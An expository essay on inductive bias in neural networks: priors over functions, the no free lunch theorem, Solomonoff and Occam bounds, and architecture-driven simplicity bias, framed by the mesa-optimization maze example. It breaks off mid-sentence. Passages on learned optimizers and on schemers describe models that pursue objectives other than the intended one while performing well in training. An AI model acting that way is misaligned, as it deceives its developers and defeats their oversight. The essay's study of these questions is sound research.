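# How Inductive Bias Determines Which Model Training Selects

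## Training data leave many models to choose from

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning algorithm prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. Neural networks depend heavily on inductive bias because a large network has so many weights, the numbers adjusted during training, that a huge variety of networks would fit the same data. Which one training selects also depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the training method. Researchers often describe the joint effect of these as a prior, a probability distribution over solutions that is in place before any data arrive. AI safety researchers study inductive bias because two models can behave alike throughout training and then behave differently in use.

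*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which an agent learns to navigate mazes by reinforcement learning, and every door in the training mazes is red. The agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but rewarding it for reaching something red would have produced the same rewards throughout training. Training never included a blue door, which would have distinguished "go to doors" from "go to red things". In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may go to a blue door or, just as skilfully, to a red object. A footnote adds that the agent may instead fail to generalise at all.

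Adding blue doors to the training mazes resolves the ambiguity about door colour, but other coincidences remain. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, described an agent that trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit and is then put in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The host, Daniel Filan, asked why developers cannot simply train on the situations the model will face. Hubinger replied that those situations keep changing, if only because the date does, and that even a model in continuous training has to respond to each new input before anyone can correct the response. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how often the remaining ambiguity causes harm.

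### Bayes' rule when hypotheses fit equally well

A learning algorithm's hypothesis space is the set of all solutions it could return. For the maze agent, it contains "go to doors", "go to red things", "turn left at every junction" and a vast number of policies with no short description. Training data rule out the ones that do badly, such as turning left every time. Inductive bias determines which of the remaining policies training selects. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the training examples. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes this definition, which is a standard one.

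A learner can have such a bias in two ways, as Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains. A restriction bias shrinks the hypothesis space. Convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, drop many of the connections of a general-purpose network and force others to share weights, which commits them to treating a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture. A soft bias rules nothing out and ranks what is there. Wilson's example is a polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J, with J large, which the learner fits by minimising

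data misfit + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1.

Suppose the data points lie on a straight line. Many settings of the coefficients give curves that pass through every point, and most of these curves oscillate sharply between the points. But the penalty on a coefficient grows with its power of x, so the perfect fit with the lowest penalty is the straight line, with every coefficient from w₂ upwards at zero. If the points lay on a cubic instead, the same learner could use the cubic term despite its larger penalty. Large networks seem to work more like this polynomial than like a small, restricted model. According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a discussion of language models and linguistics, the networks' inductive biases depend less on the hard limits of their hypothesis space than on the soft constraints inside it.

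Probability theory gives a way to write a soft bias down. Three quantities are involved. The prior P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the data. The likelihood P(D | h) is the probability of the data D if h holds. The posterior P(h | D) is the probability of h once the data are in. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

The term P(D), the overall probability of the data, is usually very hard to work out. It drops out when one divides the rule for one hypothesis by the rule for another:

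P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)].

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that evidence affects the comparison only through the likelihood ratio. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well, that ratio is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

Suppose the prior gives "go to doors" a probability of 0.001 and "go to red things" 0.003, and a policy counts as fitting if it collects the full reward in every training maze. Thousands of mazes with red doors eliminate nearly all other policies, and the survivors, including these two, had a total prior probability of only 0.005. The posteriors are then 0.2 and 0.6. Both probabilities have risen two-hundredfold, but the odds are still three to one in favour of "go to red things". Another million red-door mazes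 would not change these odds. A single maze with a blue door and a red decoy would, because "go to red things" fails there, which reduces its likelihood and therefore its posterior to zero despite its higher prior.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses an all-or-nothing likelihood to study what training finds. A function gets likelihood 1 if it reproduces every training label and 0 if it misses any. The posterior of each function that fits is its prior divided by the same constant, so differences among these posteriors come only from the prior. Exact ties are an idealisation. When one hypothesis fits slightly better than another, accumulating data can outweigh the prior.

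### What counts as one hypothesis

Writers on this subject use "hypothesis" for at least three things, often without saying which.

The word "model" can refer to a function, which assigns an output to every possible input, or to a setting of the network's weights, which in a large network number in the millions or billions. The parameter-function map, which Mingard and colleagues write as θ ↦ f_θ, takes each weight setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights. The map is many-to-one. For example, swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with their connections, can change the weight setting but leaves the function the same.

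The word "model" can also mean an algorithm, the series of steps by which the network gets from input to output. Given a thousand mazes, one network might store a route for each, while another might work out each route by trying paths and comparing them. Both compute the same function on those mazes, so an observer who sees only the routes cannot tell the networks apart. They differ on a new maze, for which the first network has no stored route.

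The difference matters because a bias at one level need not carry over to the next. For example, a training process that favours functions with simple outputs may not favour short algorithms. A claim that "most solutions" have some property means little unless the writer says whether they are counting functions, weight settings or algorithms, and how they weight each one. The difference also limits what experiments can establish. Mingard and colleagues identified a function by the labels a network gave to a test set, so each function was a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each test example. This let them count how often each function turned up, but it also meant that two networks with different internal workings counted as the same outcome whenever their labels agreed.

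### What "prior" refers to

"Prior" is also ambiguous, though the arithmetic is the same whichever meaning is used. In the philosophy of probability it often means a belief. On the subjectivist view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out, P(h) measures how confident a particular person is that h is true. The encyclopedia's article on inductive logic instead treats priors as assessments of plausibility that can rest on simplicity or on broad empirical facts, and need not express anyone's personal opinion.

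In work on neural networks the word more often refers to the distribution of functions at random initialisation, before any training. Training starts from random weights, and each random draw already computes some function, usually a useless one. Mingard and colleagues define the prior probability of a function f as

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] P(θ) dθ,

where P(θ) is the distribution of the starting weights and the bracket equals 1 when the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise. In plain terms: draw weights at random over and over, and P(f) is the fraction of draws that yield f. Nobody has to believe anything for this number to exist. It follows from the architecture and the starting distribution, which is why people call such a prior implicit. To get the matching posterior one throws away every draw that misfits the training data and looks at what remains. Gradient descent, the usual training method,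 which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, plays no part in this.

"Prior" has also come to mean the observed tendency of a whole training process, because developers do not train networks by drawing random weights until some fit the data. To measure that tendency, Mingard and colleagues trained between ten thousand and a million networks from different random starts, stopped each at zero training error and counted how often each function appeared. Strictly, these frequencies correspond to a posterior, because the networks have already been trained on the data. When people speak of the prior of gradient descent, they mean the preference these frequencies reveal for some functions over others that fit the data equally well. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes inductive biases as assumptions about the desired function before any observation and attributes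 them to learning algorithms as well as to hypotheses, which allows for both uses of "prior".

An example from Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* shows such a tendency. A classifier is trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another, then tested with the colours swapped. Sorting by shape and sorting by colour worked equally well in training, but by Hubinger's account the trained model always sorts by colour. Researchers find this out by running the training, whatever they expected beforehand.

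Whether the tendency of training agrees with the distribution at initialisation is an empirical question. They could differ if training is highly path dependent, meaning that the final model depends on the route training took as well as on the data and the prior. A single distribution over functions may then be a poor summary of what training does. A forecast about which model training will produce is a belief about that tendency, and people often base it on facts about initialisation. Much of the disagreement over such forecasts is about whether this inference is justified.

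### Models that are themselves optimizers

The policy "go to red things" does not specify how the agent carries it out. The agent might simply turn towards red pixels, or it might hold a map of the maze, compare possible routes and take the one that ends at something red. Hubinger and colleagues count only the agent with the map as an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap does not qualify just because it keeps water in the bottle, since its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search.

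Training is also a search, through weight settings, so there can be two optimizers at different levels. The base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, and the base objective is the score it improves, such as reward for reaching doors. Training produces the learned algorithm. If that algorithm itself runs a search of the kind just described, it is a learned optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", as a counterpart to "meta". The objective that guides its search is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the algorithm that the network as a whole runs, not a separate agent inside it.

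Programmers write the base objective, or train a model to supply it. They do not write the mesa-objective. For the case where the learned optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues put the relation in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)],

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here π_θ is the policy, the rule for acting, of a model with weights θ. In the first line, training chooses weights by how well the model's policy scores on the base objective O_base. In the second, the model chooses its policy by the mesa-objective O_mesa. Because O_mesa does not appear in the first line, two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy in training get the same score.

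In the training environment of the paper's second toy example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends on the lamp. A model that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can. A careful observer could work out from the delay that the lamp earns the reward, but training cannot distinguish the two models because it selects on behaviour, and they behave the same way.

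A model's behaviour in training may not reveal whether it is an optimizer, let alone what it optimizes for. Filan asked Hubinger whether this counts against defining optimizers by their internal structure. Gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, Filan said, and little is known about the insides of networks, so a behavioural definition might be easier to work with. Hubinger accepted the premise but replied that a model that searches and a model that uses a bundle of rules of thumb can behave the same way throughout training and still generalise very differently. The inductive bias of the training process determines which of the two is selected, and working out which one it favours requires knowing what each looks like inside.

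The answer is good, but it has drawbacks. The 2019 paper concedes that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that the limits of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks) make it hard to tell whether a given model is one. A footnote adds that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. So a network could fall outside the definition and still pursue an objective in a consistent and troublesome way.

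Hubinger and colleagues had reasons to expect search to appear, chiefly that it handles varied tasks well and can express a complicated policy in a short description. Hubinger's later talk concerns schemers, models that perform well in training because doing so serves a different goal of their own. Both arguments are about which models training tends to select among those that fit the data equally well. They leave open what determines a neural network's prior, meaning the tendency its training actually shows, and whether that prior favours learned optimizers and, if so, with which objectives.

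## Why a uniform prior over a large hypothesis space learns nothing

A uniform prior over a large hypothesis space makes learning impossible, even though giving every hypothesis the same probability seems like the natural way to make a learner assume nothing. The learner can store its training examples, but they carry no information about any other input. The small example below, in which the hypotheses are functions, shows why.

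A Boolean function on three-bit inputs labels each of the eight inputs, 000 to 111, with 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Suppose the true function copies the first bit, and the learner sees the labels of 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100, which are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each label halves the number of functions that fit, so eight remain. These eight agree on the five labelled inputs and give the other three (101, 110 and 111) every possible combination of labels. Four of them label 101 with 1 and four label it with 0. Under a uniform prior, each of the eight has posterior probability 1/8, so the probability that 101 has label 1 is one half, as it was before the learner saw any labels. The same is true of 110 and 111. Even after two more labels, two functions would remain, and they would disagree about the last input.

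If "copy the first bit" instead has a prior of 0.1 and the remaining 255 functions share the other 0.9 equally, the same five labels raise its posterior to about 0.80 and the probability that 101 has label 1 to about 0.89. The learner now generalises, and its predictions are correct if the true function is "copy the first bit". But another of the eight functions labels 100 with a 1 and everything else with a 0. If that were the true function, the learner would see the same five labels, make the same three predictions and get all three wrong. Averaged over the eight functions, it gets 1.5 of the 3 predictions right, the same as random guessing.

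### The no free lunch theorem

The example is a case of a general result, which Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state in a simple form. Let X be a finite set of inputs and Y a finite set of labels, and let the true function f be uniformly random among all functions from X to Y. An algorithm receives the labels of some training inputs and guesses the label of every other input. Its loss is the fraction of those unseen inputs that it gets wrong. Then every algorithm, with every choice of training inputs, has the same expected loss:

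(|Y| − 1) / |Y|.

That is 1/2 with two labels and 0.9 with ten.

For any unseen input x, equally many of the functions that match the training labels give x each possible label, because a function's value at x can change without affecting its other values. Each label therefore has probability 1/|Y| given the data. The algorithm's guess depends only on the data, so it is right with probability 1/|Y|. Averaging over the unseen inputs proves the theorem. It applies to a deep network, a coin toss and a learner that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

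Lattimore and Hutter describe their version as a special case of a theorem by David Wolpert. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit Wolpert (1996) and Cullen Schaffer (1994) with proving that every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is 50% when averaged over all two-label problems. They also describe a different theorem, from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which assumes no distribution over problems. Under this theorem, for every learner there is some task on which it probably does badly while another learner gets everything right. No learner is therefore best at every task, but the theorem leaves open whether the bad tasks ever occur.

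Theorems like Wolpert's depend on several assumptions. They count errors only on unseen inputs, so memorising the training set doesn't help. They treat all mistakes as equally bad, which is often false in practice. The most important assumption is the uniform distribution, because it makes the label of each input independent of all the others. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of someone who has seen a blue sky for a thousand years. Under a uniform prior over the possible histories of the sky's colour, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

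Learning requires a non-uniform prior, but not every non-uniform prior allows it. Lattimore and Hutter mention that some non-uniform distributions also leave all algorithms with equal loss. Others let a learner beat chance but not learn from data. Suppose each input's label comes from its own coin, and the coins have different biases. This prior is far from uniform, and a learner that knows the biases can beat chance, but seeing some labels would not improve its guesses about the others. To learn from examples, a learner needs a prior that links the labels of different inputs. In the three-bit case, the extra weight on "copy the first bit" provided that link.

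### Infinitely many hypotheses

A hypothesis space can also be infinite. The set of all computer programs, for example, is countably infinite, meaning that its members can be numbered h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. No uniform prior exists over such a set, because the probabilities in a distribution must add up to 1. If every hypothesis had the same probability p above zero, the first N hypotheses would have total probability Np, which exceeds 1 once N is larger than 1/p. If p were zero, the total would be zero.

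Because the probabilities sum to 1, at most 1/ε hypotheses can each have probability ε or more. For example, no more than 1,000 can each have probability 0.001 or more.

Network weights are real numbers, and each can be drawn uniformly from a range such as −1 to 1. The resulting distribution is uniform over weight settings but generally not over functions, because the parameter-function map is many-to-one and sends a larger share of the settings to some functions than to others.

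So a prior over all programs has to weight them unequally, but it can favour any programs. The only required preference for short programs is a weak one. For any ε > 0, only finitely many programs can have probability ε or more, so every program beyond some length falls below ε. But that length can be arbitrarily large. A prior could give zero probability to every program shorter than a million bits. It could also list the programs in any order and give them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

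### Weighting hypotheses by program length

The best-known way to fill that gap uses the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program). A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

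Most strings, like the coin tosses, can't be shortened much. There are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of n − k bits or fewer, so at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all n-bit strings can be shortened by k bits or more. For example, at most 1 string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. No algorithm can compute K for every string, but any compression program gives an upper limit on K.

Lattimore and Hutter apply the idea to a function by measuring the length of the shortest program that outputs the function's labels when given the inputs. The function "copy the last bit" is then simple even if the list of inputs has no pattern.

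In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a prior, now called the universal prior. Imagine feeding a universal computer random bits from a fair coin. A particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the prior probability of a hypothesis h is the chance that the computer outputs h:

m(h) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that output h.

The computer's language has to be one in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total at or below 1. The shortest program for h contributes 2^(−K(h)) on its own, so m(h) is at least that large. By the coding theorem, m(h) is also at most a constant times 2^(−K(h)), with the same constant for every h. All the longer programs for h together therefore change its weight by no more than a constant factor. (Solomonoff's version for predicting sequences behaves almost the same way, but the match there is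 not exact to within a constant.)

Lattimore and Hutter prove that this prior gives a free lunch when there are two labels, the training set contains all but a fixed number of the inputs, and the inputs are long enough. Under these conditions, some algorithm has an expected loss below 1/2. They call the result "unfortunately extremely weak" because it does not establish how far below 1/2 the loss is.

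They also show how much generalization depends on the training set. In one example, the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings and the true function copies the first bit. If the training set is the eight strings that begin with 0, every training label is 0. The simplest function that fits is then probably "always 0", which gets all eight remaining inputs wrong. If the training inputs are instead chosen by coin toss, the simplest function that fits is very likely the true one. A learner biased toward simple functions can therefore fail in the same way as the maze agent that saw only red doors.

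Program length depends on the programming language, that is, on the choice of universal computer, which the literature calls the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Machine V can run a program written for machine U if an interpreter comes first, so

K_V(h) ≤ K_U(h) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on h. For very long strings, c is negligible per symbol. For one particular hypothesis it can be decisive. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the inequality allows the two machines' weights for h to differ by a factor of about 2^1,000. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that someone who picks the machine after the hypothesis can make the difference as large as they like. A language could, for example, reserve a one-bit command for "go to red things".

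### The Occam bound

Although nobody can compute the universal prior, a prior that people can compute is enough for a guarantee about generalisation. Let P be any prior over a countable set of hypotheses, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Let the n training examples be independent samples from one distribution. Write R̂(h) for the fraction of training examples that h gets wrong, and R(h) for the probability that h gets a new example from the same distribution wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

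R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ].

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For one hypothesis picked in advance, it implies that the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). We allow each hypothesis a failure probability of δ × P(h). Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δ × P(h) and solving for t gives the square root in the bound. The probability that the bound fails for at least one hypothesis is at most the sum of these failure probabilities, which is at most δ because the prior adds up to at most 1.

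Suppose n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. A hypothesis with prior probability 2^−100 has an added term of about 0.06, so if it makes no training errors, its true error is at most about 6%. With prior probability 2^−10,000, the added term is about 0.59, which is useless for a two-label problem because random guessing already has an error of 0.5. The formula does not depend on the size of the hypothesis space, so the guarantee for the first hypothesis would be just as good if the space were infinite.

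A uniform prior over all two-label functions on X gives each function a probability of 2^(−|X|). The bound then stays above one half, even for a hypothesis with no training errors, until n is about 1.4 times the number of possible inputs. By then a learner could have memorised much of the function, which is consistent with the no free lunch theorem.

A uniform prior over a short list is harmless, because only the logarithm of the list's length enters the bound. Goldblum and colleagues imagine choosing the best of 100 million models by their error on 20,000 validation examples. By the bound, the gap between validation error and true error is at most about 2.4 percentage points with 99% probability, though they print 3.4%. But a uniform prior over 100 million models is extremely uneven as a prior over functions, since it assigns zero probability to every function not on the list.

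Wilson describes how to bound a network's error by training it with any method, measuring its training error, compressing it, and using the size of the compressed file to set its prior probability. The prior does not have to match the training process. If the two differ greatly, the bound is still valid but loose. Wilson reports that earlier work used compression in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where random guessing would get 90% wrong. It bounded the error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%, with 95% probability.

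The bound applies only to new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so it cannot distinguish "go to doors" from "go to red things" if every door in that distribution is red.

### Whether simplicity deserves the extra weight

Goldblum and colleagues argue that simple hypotheses should get more weight because real tasks are structured, whereas the uniform distribution in the no free lunch theorem puts almost all its weight on random-looking labellings. For such data they prove a stronger negative result. With high probability, no classifier whose description is short relative to the number of examples can do much better than guessing, even on the examples themselves. A classifier that did better could be used to compress the labels, and random labels are very unlikely to be compressible.

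Real labels can usually be compressed. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, recording that label takes about 0.15 bits instead of 1. Goldblum and colleagues added up these bits for a range of datasets, included the size of the compressed classifier, and on most datasets got totals well below the number of bits needed to store the labels directly. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks generalised even though the tables had none of the spatial structure that such networks are designed for, and bounds based on the networks' compressed size accounted for most of their performance.

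Wilson recommends a soft bias towards simplicity for learners in general. He tested his penalised 15th-order polynomial on data from three functions of differing complexity, with training sets of various sizes. The problems were small and clean, but the penalised polynomial did at least as well throughout as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial. Of those two, the quadratic did better when data were scarce and the unpenalised polynomial when they were plentiful.

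Sterkenburg accepts that every learner needs an inductive bias but denies that there is any general reason to favor simplicity. The Occam bound does not provide one, because its proof does not refer to simplicity. A huge lookup table assigned a prior probability of 2^−100 before seeing the data would get the same guarantee as a short program with that prior. Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, likewise argues that an older theorem, from 1987, does not justify preferring simple hypotheses, although it is commonly read that way.

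A predictor based on Solomonoff's universal prior eventually predicts well on any computable pattern. Sterkenburg attributes this success to the prior giving every computable predictor some positive weight, rather than to its preference for simple ones. Suppose we take any list of predictors, give predictor i a positive weight w(i), and average their predictions, updating the weights by Bayes' rule. If we measure a predictor's loss as the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened, the average's total loss never exceeds predictor i's by more than −log₂ w(i) bits, however long the sequence. For a weight of 2^−100, that limit is 100 bits. This holds for any positive weights, including ones that favour complicated predictors. Favouring simple predictors only affects which ones the average catches up with sooner.

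No real program can be universal in this sense either. Sterkenburg gives a version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor assigned a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Every learner that runs on a computer therefore has computable sequences it cannot learn, and its inductive bias determines which ones. Sterkenburg adds that any predictor favours whatever is short in some description language, so calling its bias a simplicity bias means little unless we specify which languages are allowed.

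Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) apply this criticism to neural networks in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. They start from a classical theorem that training error is a reliable guide to true error if the class of hypotheses is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), Sterkenburg defends a preference for this kind of simplicity. He argues that a learner has to trade some fit for it to get learning theory's guarantees, whether or not the truth is simple. But this simplicity is a property of the class, not of the hypotheses in it. A small class of complicated hypotheses gets the same guarantee, while the class of curves sin(αx) is too flexible to get it, even though α is its only adjustable number.

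The theorem does not cover large networks. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that standard image networks could fit random labels almost perfectly, although the same networks generalised well when trained on the true labels. Researchers responded by attributing this generalisation to the simplicity of the individual function that training finds. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no theorem connects that kind of simplicity to generalisation without further assumptions. Compression bounds come closest, but they are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the task.

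Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to support the assumption. One is to say that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. Another is that the way people collect and tidy data may build simple patterns into datasets. A third is to make only narrower claims, such as that photographs have statistical regularities that suit deep networks. They cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of a common type of network is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for other tasks, including learning from tables. This seems to conflict with the airline-delay experiment, though a network can generalise on tables and still do worse than one with a different bias.

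Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence that ordinary software compresses many ordinary datasets well, which is enough to reject the uniform distribution as a description of real tasks. This evidence does not make simplicity a general principle of learning, and Sterkenburg's argument on that point seems right. Forecasting which model training will select does not require that principle, because a network has a bias whether or not the bias is justified. The forecast does require the description language, which determines which policy is shorter. If the language has a built-in term for colour and none for doors, "go to red things" is shorter than "go to doors", and the order reverses if the built-in term is for doors instead. For a neural network, the nearest thing to such a language is its architecture, which allows many settings of the weights to express some functions and only a few to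 express others.

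## How a network's architecture sets a prior over functions

The hypotheses in this section are functions, and P(f) is again the share of random weight settings for which the network computes f. A network with two weights is small enough that we can work out exactly how unequal these shares are.

### A perceptron with two inputs

A perceptron is a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The two weights are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero, such as a bell curve.

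The input (0,0) always gives 0. The input (1,0) gives 1 when w₁ is positive, (0,1) gives 1 when w₂ is positive, and (1,1) gives 1 when w₁ + w₂ is positive. Each combination of signs has probability 1/4. If the signs differ, the output for (1,1) depends on which weight has the larger absolute value, and the two outputs are equally likely.

| Function | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Weights that compute it | P(f) |
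|---|---|---|---|
| constant 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | both negative | 1/4 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | both positive | 1/4 |
| copy x₁ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | w₁ positive and larger in size, w₂ negative | 1/8 |
| x₁ and not x₂ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| copy x₂ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | w₂ positive and larger in size, w₁ negative | 1/8 |
| x₂ and not x₁ | 0, 1, 0, 0 | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
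| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | none | 0 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | none | 0 |

The network cannot compute AND, which would need two weights that are not positive but have a positive sum, or XOR, which would need two positive weights whose sum is not positive. It also cannot compute the eight functions of two bits that output 1 for (0,0), so all ten functions have probability zero. An adjustable threshold would make AND possible, while XOR needs another layer.

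Suppose the training data consist of one example, the input (1,0) with label 1. Three functions fit: OR, "copy x₁" and "x₁ and not x₂". Their prior probabilities add up to 1/2, so OR has a posterior of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. The probability that (1,1) has label 1 rises from 1/2 to 3/4, because OR and "copy x₁" both give it that label. The probability for (0,1) stays at 1/2. A uniform prior over all sixteen functions would have left both at 1/2. This network can learn about (1,1) from (1,0) because the outputs for both inputs depend on w₁, whereas the outputs for (1,0) and (0,1) have no weight in common.

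### The bias towards unbalanced outputs

Let t be the number of inputs for which a function outputs 1. In the table, the functions with t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a total probability of 1/4 for each value of t. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that this holds for any number of inputs n. If the distribution of the weights stays the same when any weight changes sign, a perceptron without a threshold satisfies

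P(t) = 2^(−n) for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1.

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and the signs afterwards. There are 2^n ways to choose the signs, all equally likely, and each gives a different value of t. For example, if there are two weights and w₁ is larger in size, the signs (−,−), (−,+), (+,−) and (+,+) give t = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

With seven inputs, each value of t from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. Only one function has t = 0, so "constant 0" has probability 1/128. The perceptron can compute seven functions with t = 1, and their average probability is 1/896. It can compute far more functions with t near 64, so their average probability is much smaller. A uniform draw from all 2^128 Boolean functions of seven bits would produce "constant 0" with probability 2^−128.

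Mingard and colleagues (2019) describe this as a bias towards low entropy. If p is the fraction of inputs for which a function outputs 1, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function that outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs. Adding a random threshold with a large enough spread strengthens the bias, since a very large positive or negative threshold forces the same output for every input. Hidden layers of ReLU units strengthen it too. (A ReLU unit passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.) For infinitely wide networks without thresholds, they proved that an extra layer never raises the average entropy. In very deep networks of this kind, nearly every random draw computes one of the two constant functions, which are useless as classifiers.

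A perceptron without a threshold is an exception to the usual bias toward low-entropy functions if its inputs use −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. It then gives opposite outputs to opposite inputs, so exactly half its outputs are 1, which is the highest possible entropy. Adding hidden layers quickly restores the bias, but the exception shows that the prior P(f) can depend on how the inputs encode the problem as well as on the architecture.

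### Counting functions in a larger network

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) estimated P(f) by sampling. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. They checked that it could express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They then drew 10^10 random weight settings from one distribution and 10^7 from each of several others, and counted how often each function appeared.

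Some functions appeared repeatedly in 10^10 draws, although the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than 1 in 10^18 if P(f) were uniform. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed, and the choice of weight distribution made little difference. The frequencies closely followed a formula with no adjustable constants, in which the function of rank r has probability 1/(r × ln 2^128). By this formula, the most common function makes up about 1.1% of all draws.

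Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude. P(f) is clearly uneven, but that number comes from extending the formula to every function, which no sample could check.

To compare probability with simplicity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, listing its outputs in numerical order of the inputs. They measured the string's complexity with a version of the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which splits a string into words and adds a word to its dictionary for each new pattern. The complexity is 7 times the average number of words from reading the string forwards and backwards, and a constant string gets 7. In a sample of 10^8 draws, every high-probability function had low complexity.

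Counting how often random networks produce each labelling does not work for many images, because no labelling would come up twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore estimated the probabilities with a Gaussian process, a probability model that random networks approach as their layers become wider. Its estimates closely matched counts for ten images of handwritten digits. The researchers then drew 250 random weight settings for a four-layer convolutional network and estimated the probability of the labels that each gave to 1,000 photographs. Labellings with higher probability were simpler, meaning that fewer photographs lay close to an input with a different label.

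The same method can estimate how well the prior matches a real task. Let P(S) be the total prior probability of all functions that fit a training set S of m examples, which is the chance that random weights get every training label right. If one draws a function from the posterior, its expected error ε satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

A uniform prior over two-label functions gives P(S) = 2^(−m), which puts the limit on ε slightly above one half. For 10,000 handwritten digits sorted into 0–4 and 5–9, Valle Pérez and colleagues got a limit of 13.4% for the convolutional network, against a measured error of 2.3%. By the formula, this limit corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 10^−620, compared with about 10^−3010 under a uniform prior. As they replaced more of the labels with random ones, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude. Applying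 the limit to networks trained by gradient descent also requires assuming that this training roughly samples from the posterior.

### Why probable functions are simple

High probability goes with low complexity for a general reason. Suppose we rank all the functions from most to least probable. A function f with probability P(f) can rank no lower than place 1/P(f), because every function ranked above it is at least as probable and the probabilities sum to 1. Writing down its rank therefore takes at most about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights could compute the ranking and look up f. So the shortest description of f, whose length is its Kolmogorov complexity, is at most about log₂(1/P(f)) bits longer than the description of the architecture and weight distribution. This gives an upper limit on P(f) that halves with each additional bit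 of Kolmogorov complexity.

In practice K(f) stands for a computable substitute such as Lempel–Ziv complexity, and the bound is

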